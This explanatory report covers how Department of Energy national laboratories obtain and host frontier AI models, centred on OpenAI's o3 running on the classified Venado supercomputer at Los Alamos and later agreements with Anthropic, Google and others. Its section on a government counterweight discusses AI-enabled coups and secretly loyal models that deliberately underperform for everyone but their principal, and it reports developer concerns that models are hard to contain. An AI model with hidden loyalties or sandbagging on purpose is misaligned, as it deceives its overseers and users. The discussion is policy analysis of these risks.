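# Department of Energy national laboratories as government hosts for frontier AI models

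## What are the national laboratories, and why give them frontier models?

The United States Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. The federal government owns these research sites, and outside contractors run all but one. Three design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Others operate particle accelerators, X-ray sources and some of the world's fastest computers, and do research in physics, materials, biology and energy. Since 2025, several laboratories have run or used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models come from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November 2025, the department took charge of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

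The stated purpose of giving the laboratories frontier models is mostly research, but some people see a second purpose. A few companies have the strongest models for months before anyone else can use them, and a government body with guaranteed access to the same models might stop the people who control them from holding that advantage alone. Whether a laboratory could serve this purpose depends on who directs it, what kind of access it gets and what it does with the model.

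### Who owns, who runs, who decides

The arrangement predates the department. It began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and Congress continued it in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that the government sets the objectives of a laboratory's research and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations. According to an overview from Jefferson Lab, one of the 17 laboratories, the only exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs directly.

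According to Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service study *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, the department uses contractors to run national laboratories because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them, so they can recruit scientists whom a government agency would struggle to attract. Most of the contractors are universities, nonprofits or companies set up for the purpose. Iowa State University runs Ames, Stanford runs the accelerator laboratory SLAC, and UChicago Argonne LLC runs Argonne. Contracts last up to five years, but the department can renew them after a review and often does. Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964.

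The 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a legal status that lets them see government and supplier data, including trade secrets, that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, Gallo explains, each center must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These terms could give some reassurance to a developer deciding whom to trust with its most valuable property.

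The laboratories' independence has limits. Each may spend part of its money on research that its own staff propose. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), this research came to $1.01 billion across 2,648 projects, or 4.25% of the laboratories' cost base, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The department reviews even these projects and must agree to each one before work starts. A laboratory with a powerful model would therefore hold it on behalf of the department, whose secretary answers to the president.

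### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories, which work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The science laboratories mainly do civilian research, and they are chiefly the ten that belong to the department's Office of Science. Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), which reproduces a summary for a House hearing, lists the ten: Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC and Thomas Jefferson. Four more laboratories belong to neither group.

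The table adds up figures for individual laboratories. The cost columns come from the department's report to Congress and include work for other customers. The funding columns come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) and cover only the department's own money.

| Group | Costs, FY2025 | Of which, work for outside customers | Department funding, FY2026 | Department funding, FY2027 request |
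|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weapons laboratories | $11.9 billion | $2.1 billion | $11.0 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Ten Office of Science laboratories | $8.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $7.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Four others (Idaho, National Energy Technology, Rockies, Savannah River) | $3.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| All 17 | $23.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $21.4 billion | $23.0 billion |

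The weapons laboratories account for half the spending, and the 2027 request would widen the gap between them and the science laboratories. Some of the science laboratories' apparent decline may come from how the request lists funding, because it leaves about $6 billion without a named site, more than twice the 2026 amount. House appropriators also proposed $8.53 billion for the Office of Science, more than the $7.14 billion the president requested.

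Nuclear weapons make up 86% of the 2027 budget at Los Alamos and science programs 0.61%, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Sandia's budget is more mixed, with about 63% for weapons and about 29% for work for other bodies, such as the Defense Department, the FBI and the CIA, according to the group's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026).

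The science laboratories are not purely civilian either. Argonne's 2026 funding includes $12.5 million for weapons activities, a little over 1% of its total, and Pacific Northwest did more than a quarter of its 2025 work for customers outside the department. "Civilian scientific custodian" is still a fair description of Argonne or Brookhaven, but a poor one of Los Alamos, where OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install a model.

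Staff figures vary with which jobs are included. When it announced the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy cited roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) gives about 15,000, but that figure covers only scientists. Many outsiders also use the sites. The DOE Office of Science has 27 user facilities, which provide shared instruments and computers to nearly 40,000 people a year.

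The Office of Science's main computing research program received $1.12 billion in 2026. *The President's 2027 Budget* proposes a further $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. That money is uncertain because, according to Hill Heat's summary, $1.2 billion would move to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which the House bill did not fund.

### Four levels of access

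An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that training produces. Software combines them with a user's request to compute an answer. Whoever holds the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer, and can retrain it to strip out its safeguards. Developers therefore guard weights closely, and most government users never get near them. Access comes in four levels:

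1. A commercial account. Laboratory staff log in much as any business customer would. The model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the developer can end the service.

2. A government cloud service. The model runs in a separate part of a cloud company's system that meets federal security rules, so staff can give it more sensitive material. The weights stay in company hands.

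3. Weights on a government machine, or hosting. The developer delivers the model to a computer that the government owns or controls. Sensitive data can stay on site, and the developer loses much of its power to watch the model's use or switch it off. A contract can restore some of that power: OpenAI's agreement for Los Alamos provided for "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security work.

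4. Early access. The recipient uses a model before its public release, or uses one that the developer never releases.

Hosting and early access are easy to confuse, but much of the debate depends on the difference. Hosting determines where a model runs and who controls the machine, while early access determines when the recipient gets the model. OpenAI had already released o1, the model it named in the Los Alamos agreement, to paying customers in December 2024, so the laboratory stood to gain control and privacy but no head start. A tester who logs in to a developer's servers two weeks before a launch gets early access without any control over the machine. A hosted copy also becomes outdated unless the developer keeps delivering new weights.

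### The argument for a counterweight

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One of its three risk factors is exclusive access, meaning that a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. If many parties had the same abilities, they could keep one another in check.

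The first premise, that developers hold stronger models than the public has, is true now. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the gap permanent rather than a matter of months.

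The next condition is that a few insiders decide how those models are used, and the evidence for this is thinner. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that many employees could use their company's best models, but it worried that companies would restrict dangerous abilities, AI would replace the researchers who now need access, and chief executives could demand unrestricted use for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research on models that companies run internally, raises the related danger that power could build up inside a developer without outsiders noticing. Mills found employees who fear that executives will put profit before safety, but this complaint about judgment falls short of evidence that anyone is hoarding a model for political ends.

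The last step in the argument is that insiders would have less of an advantage if an outside body had the same model. In some cases it is clear how this would work. A defender with an equally good hacking model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. An auditor with equally good AI has a better chance of finding a secret loyalty, Forethought's term for a hidden disposition to serve one person.

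But a laboratory with the same weights as the developer would not have the same power, because the developer might run millions of copies while the laboratory has chips for only a few thousand. The model could also be compromised before it arrives. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal system might fully help whoever it is loyal to and deliberately underperform for everyone else. An institution that has the model also needs staff whose job is to use it as a check, since giving chemists a better research tool doesn't restrain anyone.

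Choosing a government recipient raises a further difficulty. Forethought names heads of state and military officials, alongside the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to stage such a coup. Giving a model to a laboratory under presidential direction could therefore move the danger from the AI project to the government. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities among several trusted parties, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and never leaving them with a single actor. National laboratories are not on that list, though one could be added. On this reading, the argument supports making a laboratory one of several recipients but gives little support for making it the only one.

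Developers are holding models back because, according to Mills's sources, the systems are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping it at a laboratory wouldn't make it safe either, and the laboratory would need containment at least as good as the developer's.

### Four jobs for a recipient

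"Giving the laboratories access" can mean at least four different jobs, and each needs something different.

The simplest use of a frontier model at a national laboratory is in the laboratory's own research. A commercial account is enough for much of this work, but hosting the model helps when the data are secret. Research use spreads ability beyond the developer, but its value as a check on the developer is indirect, because it comes from building a staff who know what these systems can do.

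The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page describes adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behavior, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. Few private testers can match the laboratories' knowledge of nuclear weapons. Testers need early access to a model but can often work without its weights, although searching for secret loyalties would require access to the model's internals and training data. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, points out that testing before release suits products whose main risk is to the consumer, such as cars and toys. But a model that can do harm inside the company developing it needs testing before the company itself starts using it.

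As custodian, a laboratory would keep the weights safe, which is the role closest to what the weapons laboratories already do with nuclear secrets. It would have to host the model, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. A laboratory could instead take a more limited role and hold only a digital fingerprint of the model. Forethought suggests taking the fingerprint straight after training and storing it in several safe places, so that anyone can later check whether somebody has altered the weights.

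To watch the developer, a laboratory needs information more than it needs the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the information an overseer would need into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Forethought would add how much computing power each use consumes, since a large unexplained project is one of the few outward signs of misuse. Laboratory scientists could interpret such records well, but the laboratories' special status gives them no general power to demand records from a private company. A laboratory could do this job only if the developer agreed or an agency with legal authority obtained the records for it.

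## How did an OpenAI model come to run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos?

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. By the end of August, its o3 model was running there on a classified network, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories could use it. OpenAI keeps o3's weights secret, so the installation put a copy of a valuable trade secret on a government machine. Both sides have been fairly open about what they want from the arrangement but much less open about its terms.

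### Why Los Alamos wanted its own copy

The weapons laboratories were already using OpenAI's models. In May 2024, according to Sandia Lab News, Sandia set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the Venado agreement, it counted hundreds of uses of OpenAI models across the national laboratories, from designing materials to developing quantum algorithms. But a service for unclassified questions can't be used with classified data, such as data from nuclear tests, and much of the work at Los Alamos involves such data.

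OpenAI and Los Alamos had also worked together to test whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. Los Alamos had assessed the reasoning of o1, the model OpenAI later named in the agreement. The laboratory did not say whether it had access to o1 before the public release.

In *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, Dickman (2025) interviewed Pruet, the director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, two months after the announcement. They discussed OpenAI's new reasoning models, and when Dickman asked how all this made him feel, Pruet answered, "Like we're behind." He thought the companies were so far ahead, and investing so heavily, that working with them was the only option. But he also compared AI to oil and food, which a country can't let somebody else control. Hosting gives the government only part of that control, because it can run a copy of the model on its own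 machine but still depends on the company for the next one.

### What the two sides announced

OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series was OpenAI's line of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure but did not explain what Microsoft would do at Los Alamos.

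The two announcements differ in emphasis, and the Los Alamos one turned out to be closer to what happened. OpenAI listed basic science and disease first among the uses. It treated nuclear security separately, as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and did not mention a classified network. Los Alamos said that the model would serve national security research and that Venado would move to a classified network, where the three weapons laboratories would share it.

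The agreement covers researchers at three of the 17 national laboratories, though some press coverage made it sound much broader. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to the model, but OpenAI had written only that the national laboratories host about that many.

### The machine

Los Alamos inaugurated Venado in April 2024. It contains 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Another 920 superchips have only ordinary processors. A typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs, Pruet told Dickman.

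Keating (2026), who visited Los Alamos for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, gives Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations a second, and its world rank as 22nd. Venado doesn't rank first despite that speed because the two figures are based on different kinds of arithmetic. The 10-exaflop figure is for the fast, low-precision arithmetic that is good enough for AI. The ranking uses the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations need, which Venado performs at about a tenth of an exaflop.

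OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so any estimate of how it fits on Venado has to assume one. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up a terabyte of memory. If each Grace Hopper has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, as the first version of the chip did, 11 of them could hold the weights, and 16 would leave about half a terabyte for handling users' requests. Using 16 chips per copy, Venado could run 160 copies at once, each serving many people. It could also easily fit a model several times larger.

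Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale the largest models had reached by 2025, would occupy every GPU in Venado for about three years if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. Los Alamos therefore has enough computing power to use a frontier model, and perhaps to adjust one, but not to train a comparable one from scratch.

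The model also shares the machine with other work. Weapons scientists use Venado for simulations in which they give a virtual warhead a defect and then, as the laboratory's computing director Gary Grider told Vox, "blow it up 1000 different ways". These simulations run on physics software, not o3. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said how many of the chips are reserved for the language model.

### The move to the classified network

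Venado spent its first year on open research. Scientists from the University of California, the University of Michigan and other universities could use it, Pruet said in March 2025. One Los Alamos team used its GPUs to build machine-learning models of how atoms interact. The team built each model within 24 hours, using calculations that would otherwise have taken weeks.

That example comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (May 1, 2025), which described the machine as already moving to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, an associate director of the laboratory, said in it that the laboratory had always planned the move, but it "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI".

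The exact date the move finished is unclear. Vox puts it in August 2025 and reports that the system first served a wide range of science. But when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was in service, it placed the move "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe the same month. Perhaps the machine moved in the spring and the classified AI service opened in August. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), its annual grading of Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, narrows the date only to the year ending September 30, 2025. NNSA praised Triad in the report for its "rapid and cross-functional teaming to take the system to the red", where "red" means the classified side.

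If Vox's dates are right, scientists without security clearances could have had access to o3 on Venado for up to three or four months, but if the laboratory's dates are right, they probably never used it there.

Open science lost access to Venado when the machine moved to the new network. The move cut off a number of research projects, according to Vox, and outside researchers without clearances could not have kept using the machine. Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory and had planned the move from the start, so it is unsurprising that it put defense work first. Still, anyone who wants a laboratory to host a model for civilian science would need a way to prevent the same thing from happening again.

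### How the weights got in

The computers at Los Alamos have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI had to bring the model to the lab, where the data is kept. In May 2025, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying o3's weights in locked metal briefcases.

On the assumptions above, a frontier model's weights would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone, so a person could carry them by hand. Running the model requires a much bulkier computer, which Los Alamos already had.

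To run the model, someone also had to install software that spreads its weights across many chips and handles requests from many users, and make that software work on a machine OpenAI did not design. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has described this step or said who carried it out.

The government also had to approve the system. NNSA wrote in its evaluation that Triad had advanced AI across the laboratory through partnerships with industry and had received an "authorization to operate" on NNSA's supercomputing environment, which is an official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system. NNSA did not name OpenAI in this passage, so it probably refers to o3, but this is not certain. In the same section, NNSA complained that Triad had too many competing priorities, which delayed the authorization of security plans. Those delays might explain part of the wait between the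 briefcases in May and the announcement in August, although NNSA did not connect the two.

Users type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with the public ChatGPT. Vox reports that they include scientists at Sandia and Livermore as well as Los Alamos. Grider said that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

### Who controls the copy

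Because the network is isolated, OpenAI cannot switch the model off remotely or watch requests as they arrive. When OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the agreement and the start of service, they did not state the price or the terms that would answer most other questions about the arrangement.

The weights sit on a government machine that Triad operates. Neither side said whether OpenAI can demand the copy back, or whether encryption prevents the machine's administrators from making another. The armed guards suggest that OpenAI worried about theft on the way, but they aren't evidence of what happened after the handover. Taking the copy back might be awkward because storage that has been inside a classified machine normally stays classified, so destroying the copy would be simpler.

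OpenAI's promise to review use cases doesn't specify who does the reviewing or whether the company can refuse a use. In January, OpenAI described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing materials. By August, Los Alamos was listing research on how plutonium ages, which helps to keep existing warheads in service, alongside safeguards against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directed the laboratory's AI office by the time of Vox's visit, suggested that AI tools could also help to develop safer high explosives and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. Reviewers might disagree about whether such work is nuclear security or weapons development, which could lead to a dispute.

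Vox writes that o3 now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Being on the classified network does not give it access to every file, however. Grider showed Keating a tape library of nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. The announcements do not specify which collections o3 can search, or whether it can read only what a user pastes in.

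Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data, which changes its weights. This would be an obvious way to teach o3 about weapons science, but OpenAI and Los Alamos did not say whether the laboratory may do it. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI, but this could refer to the laboratory's own models. A scientist can also give o3 a secret document to read without changing its weights. A model fine-tuned on secret data, however, might reveal that data to anyone who asked the right questions, so the laboratory would have to treat the new weights as classified, and most OpenAI staff could not look at them.

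A developer can replace an online model overnight, but a new model for Venado has to arrive on physical media or through some other controlled transfer, and it may need new security approval. The wording "o1 or another o-series model" let OpenAI deliver a model newer than o1, but OpenAI did not publicly commit to any deliveries after the first.

Developers usually look for misuse of their public models by monitoring what customers do with them. On Venado, that job falls to Triad and NNSA unless OpenAI's staff have access to the system. The agreement provides for consultations with OpenAI researchers who have security clearances, so a few employees could in principle learn about classified uses. OpenAI did not say whether these researchers read records of users' prompts or only give advice when asked.

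### How old was the model on its first day?

On August 28, 2025, 210 days after the agreement, Los Alamos announced that o3 was running. The days in the table are counted back from that date.

| Event | Date | Days before August 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1 | December 5, 2024 | 266 |
| OpenAI and Los Alamos announce the agreement | January 30, 2025 | 210 |
| OpenAI releases o3 | April 16, 2025 | 134 |
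| The weights of o3 reach Los Alamos | May 2025 | 89 to 119 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 21 |

By the time of the announcement, paying customers had therefore been using o3 for 134 days, and OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 as its leading public model three weeks earlier. Los Alamos still called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model. In an almost identical statement on the same day, NNSA (2025) wrote "latest o-series reasoning models", which was safer because GPT-5 is not part of that series.

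The lag is shorter if counted from May, when the o3 weights reached Los Alamos. That was between two and six weeks after the model's public release, and o3 was still OpenAI's leading public model, so most of the lag built up after the weights arrived. The agreement's loose wording also helped by allowing OpenAI to deliver o3 instead of o1, which would have been almost nine months old when the classified service opened.

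On either count, the laboratory hosted the model but got it only after the public did. People inside OpenAI must have had GPT-5 while the weapons laboratories were still waiting for o3, so the arrangement was worth very little as a check on those insiders.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI presented the deal in Washington to members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. Its product chief, Kevin Weil, was due to give them an off-the-record demonstration of capabilities that the company planned to release by the end of March. Watching a demonstration is much more limited than testing a model, but it would have given the officials an early look at newer technology than the agreement guaranteed to the scientists.

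### What runs at Los Alamos in late 2026?

In April 2026, o3 was still the only OpenAI model that Vox named as running on Venado. A newer one may have been added without an announcement, since the two sides disclose little. If not, scientists at the weapons laboratories are using a model that was released to the public nearly 20 months ago. It had been public for just over four months when the service was announced.

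Two new systems, Mission and Vision, are coming to Los Alamos, but slowly. The department announced the plans in October 2025, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other for less classified science, and that the projects that lost access to Venado are a major reason for building them.

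Vox expected both systems to start up in the summer of 2026, and in August 2025 Los Alamos had mentioned a new AI machine for basic research coming within a year. But in July 2026, NNSA (2026) said that only a first server, for testing, would arrive that summer, and that it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Scientists who lost access to Venado in 2025 may have to wait two years or more for a full replacement. NNSA said the new systems will support AI agents as well as conventional simulation, but did not say which developer's models, if any, will run on them.

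## What else did AI companies agree with the laboratories in 2025?

Developers made several other arrangements with the laboratories in 2025, all looser than the one for Venado. Anthropic supplied accounts to everyone at Lawrence Livermore, Google offered its science tools to all 17 laboratories, and 24 organizations signed memoranda with the department in December. When announcing these arrangements, no developer promised the laboratories its weights or an unreleased general-purpose model. Google came closest, with a program that gave scientists some tools before their general sale.

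| Arrangement | Date | Who could use it | Model or tool | Level of access | Price | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Scientist AI Jam | February 2025 | More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI models | Trial event | Not stated | No |
| Claude at Lawrence Livermore | July 9, 2025 | The whole laboratory, about 10,000 people | Claude for Enterprise | Commercial account | Not stated | No |
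| Lawrence Berkeley's CBorg portal | From 2024 | All staff | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok | Commercial cloud | Free to staff; the laboratory pays | No |
| Google's accelerated access program | December 18, 2025 | Scientists at all 17 laboratories | AI co-scientist, with three more tools to follow | Preview of a cloud service | Not stated | Only Google's standard preview terms |
| Gemini for Government | August 2025; offered to the laboratories on December 18 | The department and all 17 laboratories | Gemini 3 and related tools | Government cloud service | $0.47 per agency | Same standard terms as for other agencies |
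| OpenAI's memorandum | December 18, 2025 | No number given | None specified | Left to later agreements | None | No |
| Anthropic's Genesis partnership | December 18, 2025 | Potentially all 17 laboratories | Claude and a team of engineers | Not specified | Not stated | No |
| Memoranda with 21 other organizations | December 18, 2025 | No number given | Varies | Not specified | Not stated | No |

### Accounts at Livermore and Berkeley

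In late February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tested frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week, so the scientists got the model soon after its release but not before the public did.

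Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, then ran a pilot with Claude and held an event in March where about 3,200 of its staff tried the model. In July it extended access to everyone at the laboratory. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* gives a total of about 10,000 people with access to Claude, whether or not they used it.

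Claude for Enterprise, the version that Anthropic sells to large organizations, logs activity and lets the customer decide which employees can use which features. The service was for unclassified work, though Anthropic suggested that it could help teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects" and listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*, some unclassified data could not be used with the service until Anthropic had a version approved at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. Livermore therefore started with a commercial account and expected to get a government cloud service later.

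Livermore staff could expect new Claude models soon after other business customers got them, while Venado was still running o3 in April 2026. Livermore's cheaper, less exclusive access therefore probably gave scientists the better model for unclassified questions.

Lawrence Berkeley, a science laboratory, didn't need an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude to its employees. Its computing staff built CBorg, a portal where employees can choose among models from several developers. The portal predates the other arrangements and had more than 450 users by September 2024, according to Berkeley Lab's *AI at Your Fingertips* (2024). CBorg gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, OpenAI's models through Microsoft's and Gemini through Google's. Berkeley Lab's *CBorg* page lists o3, so civilian scientists at Berkeley could use the same model that Los Alamos put considerable effort into hosting.

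Berkeley Lab's *About the CBorg AI Portal* explains that the laboratory contracts with the cloud companies on the terms they give to business customers. Staff pay nothing because the laboratory's IT division covers the cost. According to Berkeley Lab's *Introducing the CBORG AI Portal*, the outside services process users' data but do not save it or train on it. When the portal opened, staff could not use it for personal data or for controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive but not secret material.

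Berkeley also hosts models on its own machines, including Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their developers publish the weights, so the laboratory could download them without negotiating with anyone. Data sent to these models never leaves the laboratory's network, but Berkeley told its staff that the commercial models give better answers.

### The December memoranda

On December 18, 2025, less than a month after the president launched the Genesis Mission, the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, the consulting firm Accenture and XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each signatory either had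 an active project with the department or its laboratories or had answered a public request for information. Those conditions were easy to meet, and the department invited more organizations to apply.

The department listed who had signed but didn't attach the memoranda or say what each signatory would provide. The memoranda probably differ. The chief executive of Radical AI, a New York company that uses robots and AI to run experiments, told FedScoop that the company "went back and forth" with the department to fit its memorandum to its expertise (*Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*).

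According to OpenAI, its memorandum provides for sharing information and coordinating activities, and allows for "potential follow-on agreements" as specific projects take shape. OpenAI named fusion energy as one area to explore. The models it mentioned were ones the laboratories already had, including the one on Venado, and it gave no price or delivery date.

Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. It wrote that it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of its engineers, who would build agents (models that take actions) for the department's most important problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic also mentioned "potential future arrangements", which suggests the two sides had yet to settle much of this.

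Some press coverage was less cautious. EnergyNow (2025) reported that Anthropic "will supply" Claude and a dedicated engineering team. It also described OpenAI as deploying models under its memorandum, although OpenAI had presented the deployments as already done and the memorandum as a way to explore further work.

### What a memorandum binds the parties to

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together. The National Energy Technology Laboratory's guide *Technology Transfer* says such memoranda are not legally binding and are unsuitable for the specific tasks of a project. Lawyers at Berkeley Lab define one as an "aspirational statement of intentions" in *What do I do if I have an MOU for review?* Jefferson Lab's policy, *Memorandum of Agreement / Memorandum of Understanding (MOA/MOU)*, bars staff from using memoranda to commit or transfer money. Oak Ridge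 National Laboratory's *Mechanisms for Partnering*, an older table of partnership types, lists "None" under the resources that each side commits.

These are the laboratories' general definitions, whereas the December memoranda are with the department itself. A document's wording also matters more than its title, and a memorandum can contain a binding clause, for example on confidentiality. Still, OpenAI's description fits the usual pattern well. If OpenAI never sent the department another model, the department probably couldn't sue.

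A memorandum can be firmer than OpenAI's appears to be without becoming a contract. In July 2026, Oklahoma published one that it had signed with the department about hosting a nuclear campus. According to the state, the memorandum obligates no money and gives nobody a right to sue, but it commits both sides to negotiate a further agreement and lists what that agreement must settle. OpenAI mentioned only a path toward possible agreements. The Oklahoma case also suggests that such memoranda need not be secret.

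Suppose Argonne wanted every new model from a developer a month before its public release. In a memorandum, the developer could say it hoped to provide the models, then stop whenever it liked. Under a purchase contract, it would have to deliver them on agreed dates at an agreed price, and Argonne could seek a remedy if it did not. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would also bind both sides, but it would require them to do research together, perhaps by designing tests for each model.

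*DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), the U.S. Department of Energy order that governs CRADAs, requires the outside partner to contribute more than money or equipment to the joint work. A developer that only wanted to supply a chatbot would therefore need a different kind of agreement. A federal contracting officer can approve a category of routine projects in advance, but not if the work is classified. A CRADA for a model on a classified network like Venado's would therefore need individual approval.

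In return, the partner gets legal protection that a memorandum lacks. The laboratory can keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years, and the partner gets an option on an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. A developer showing scientists an unreleased model would probably also want a nondisclosure agreement. A binding promise of early access might therefore be even harder for outsiders to examine than the December memoranda.

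The department later prepared binding agreements for the Genesis Mission. In July 2026 it posted *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612*, a template for teams that win Genesis research awards. An "other transaction" is a contract that is exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules. According to ExecutiveGov, the department has had the power to make these contracts since the late 1970s but had not used it before. It could in principle use the same power to secure access to models.

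### Google's accelerated access

Google was the only developer to mention early access in December, and it also named products and gave rough dates. In *Google DeepMind supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, Kohli and Lue (2025) promised "an accelerated access program for scientists at all 17 DOE National Laboratories" that would cover Google's "frontier AI for Science models and agentic tools". By the following July, Kohli and Narain (2026) were calling it "an early access program" in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*.

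The first tool, available that day, was AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model that reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. Three more were due in early 2026: AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms; AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of DNA that does not code for proteins; and WeatherNext, a family of forecasting models. WeatherNext was not new to the government, since the National Hurricane Center was already using Google's forecasts.

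The laboratories got some of these tools before most customers. Co-scientist was still in "private preview" in May 2026 (Kohli and Matias, *Gemini for Science*), but the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the seed and pesticide business Bayer Crop Science were also using it. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025) dates the start of AlphaEvolve's private preview on Google Cloud to December 9, 2025, and the start of general sales to July 2026. If the laboratories received AlphaEvolve in early 2026 as planned, they got it after the first preview customers but roughly four to six months before general sales began.

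This is early access to products built on Gemini, not to the next Gemini model. The distinction isn't absolute, because a well-designed group of agents can do things the underlying model cannot do alone. A few months' lead could be useful to a chemist, but the government would learn very little from it about what Google's strongest internal models can do. Google could also offer the same lead to any company it chose.

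Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), in the version from a month before the announcement, limited customers to using preview products for evaluation and testing unless Google permitted other uses in writing. Customers also needed Google's written agreement, which could be an email, to publish work based on co-scientist. Google may have given the laboratories better terms. If it didn't, scientists at publicly funded institutions needed a supplier's permission to publish, which is hard to reconcile with the independence the government expects of them.

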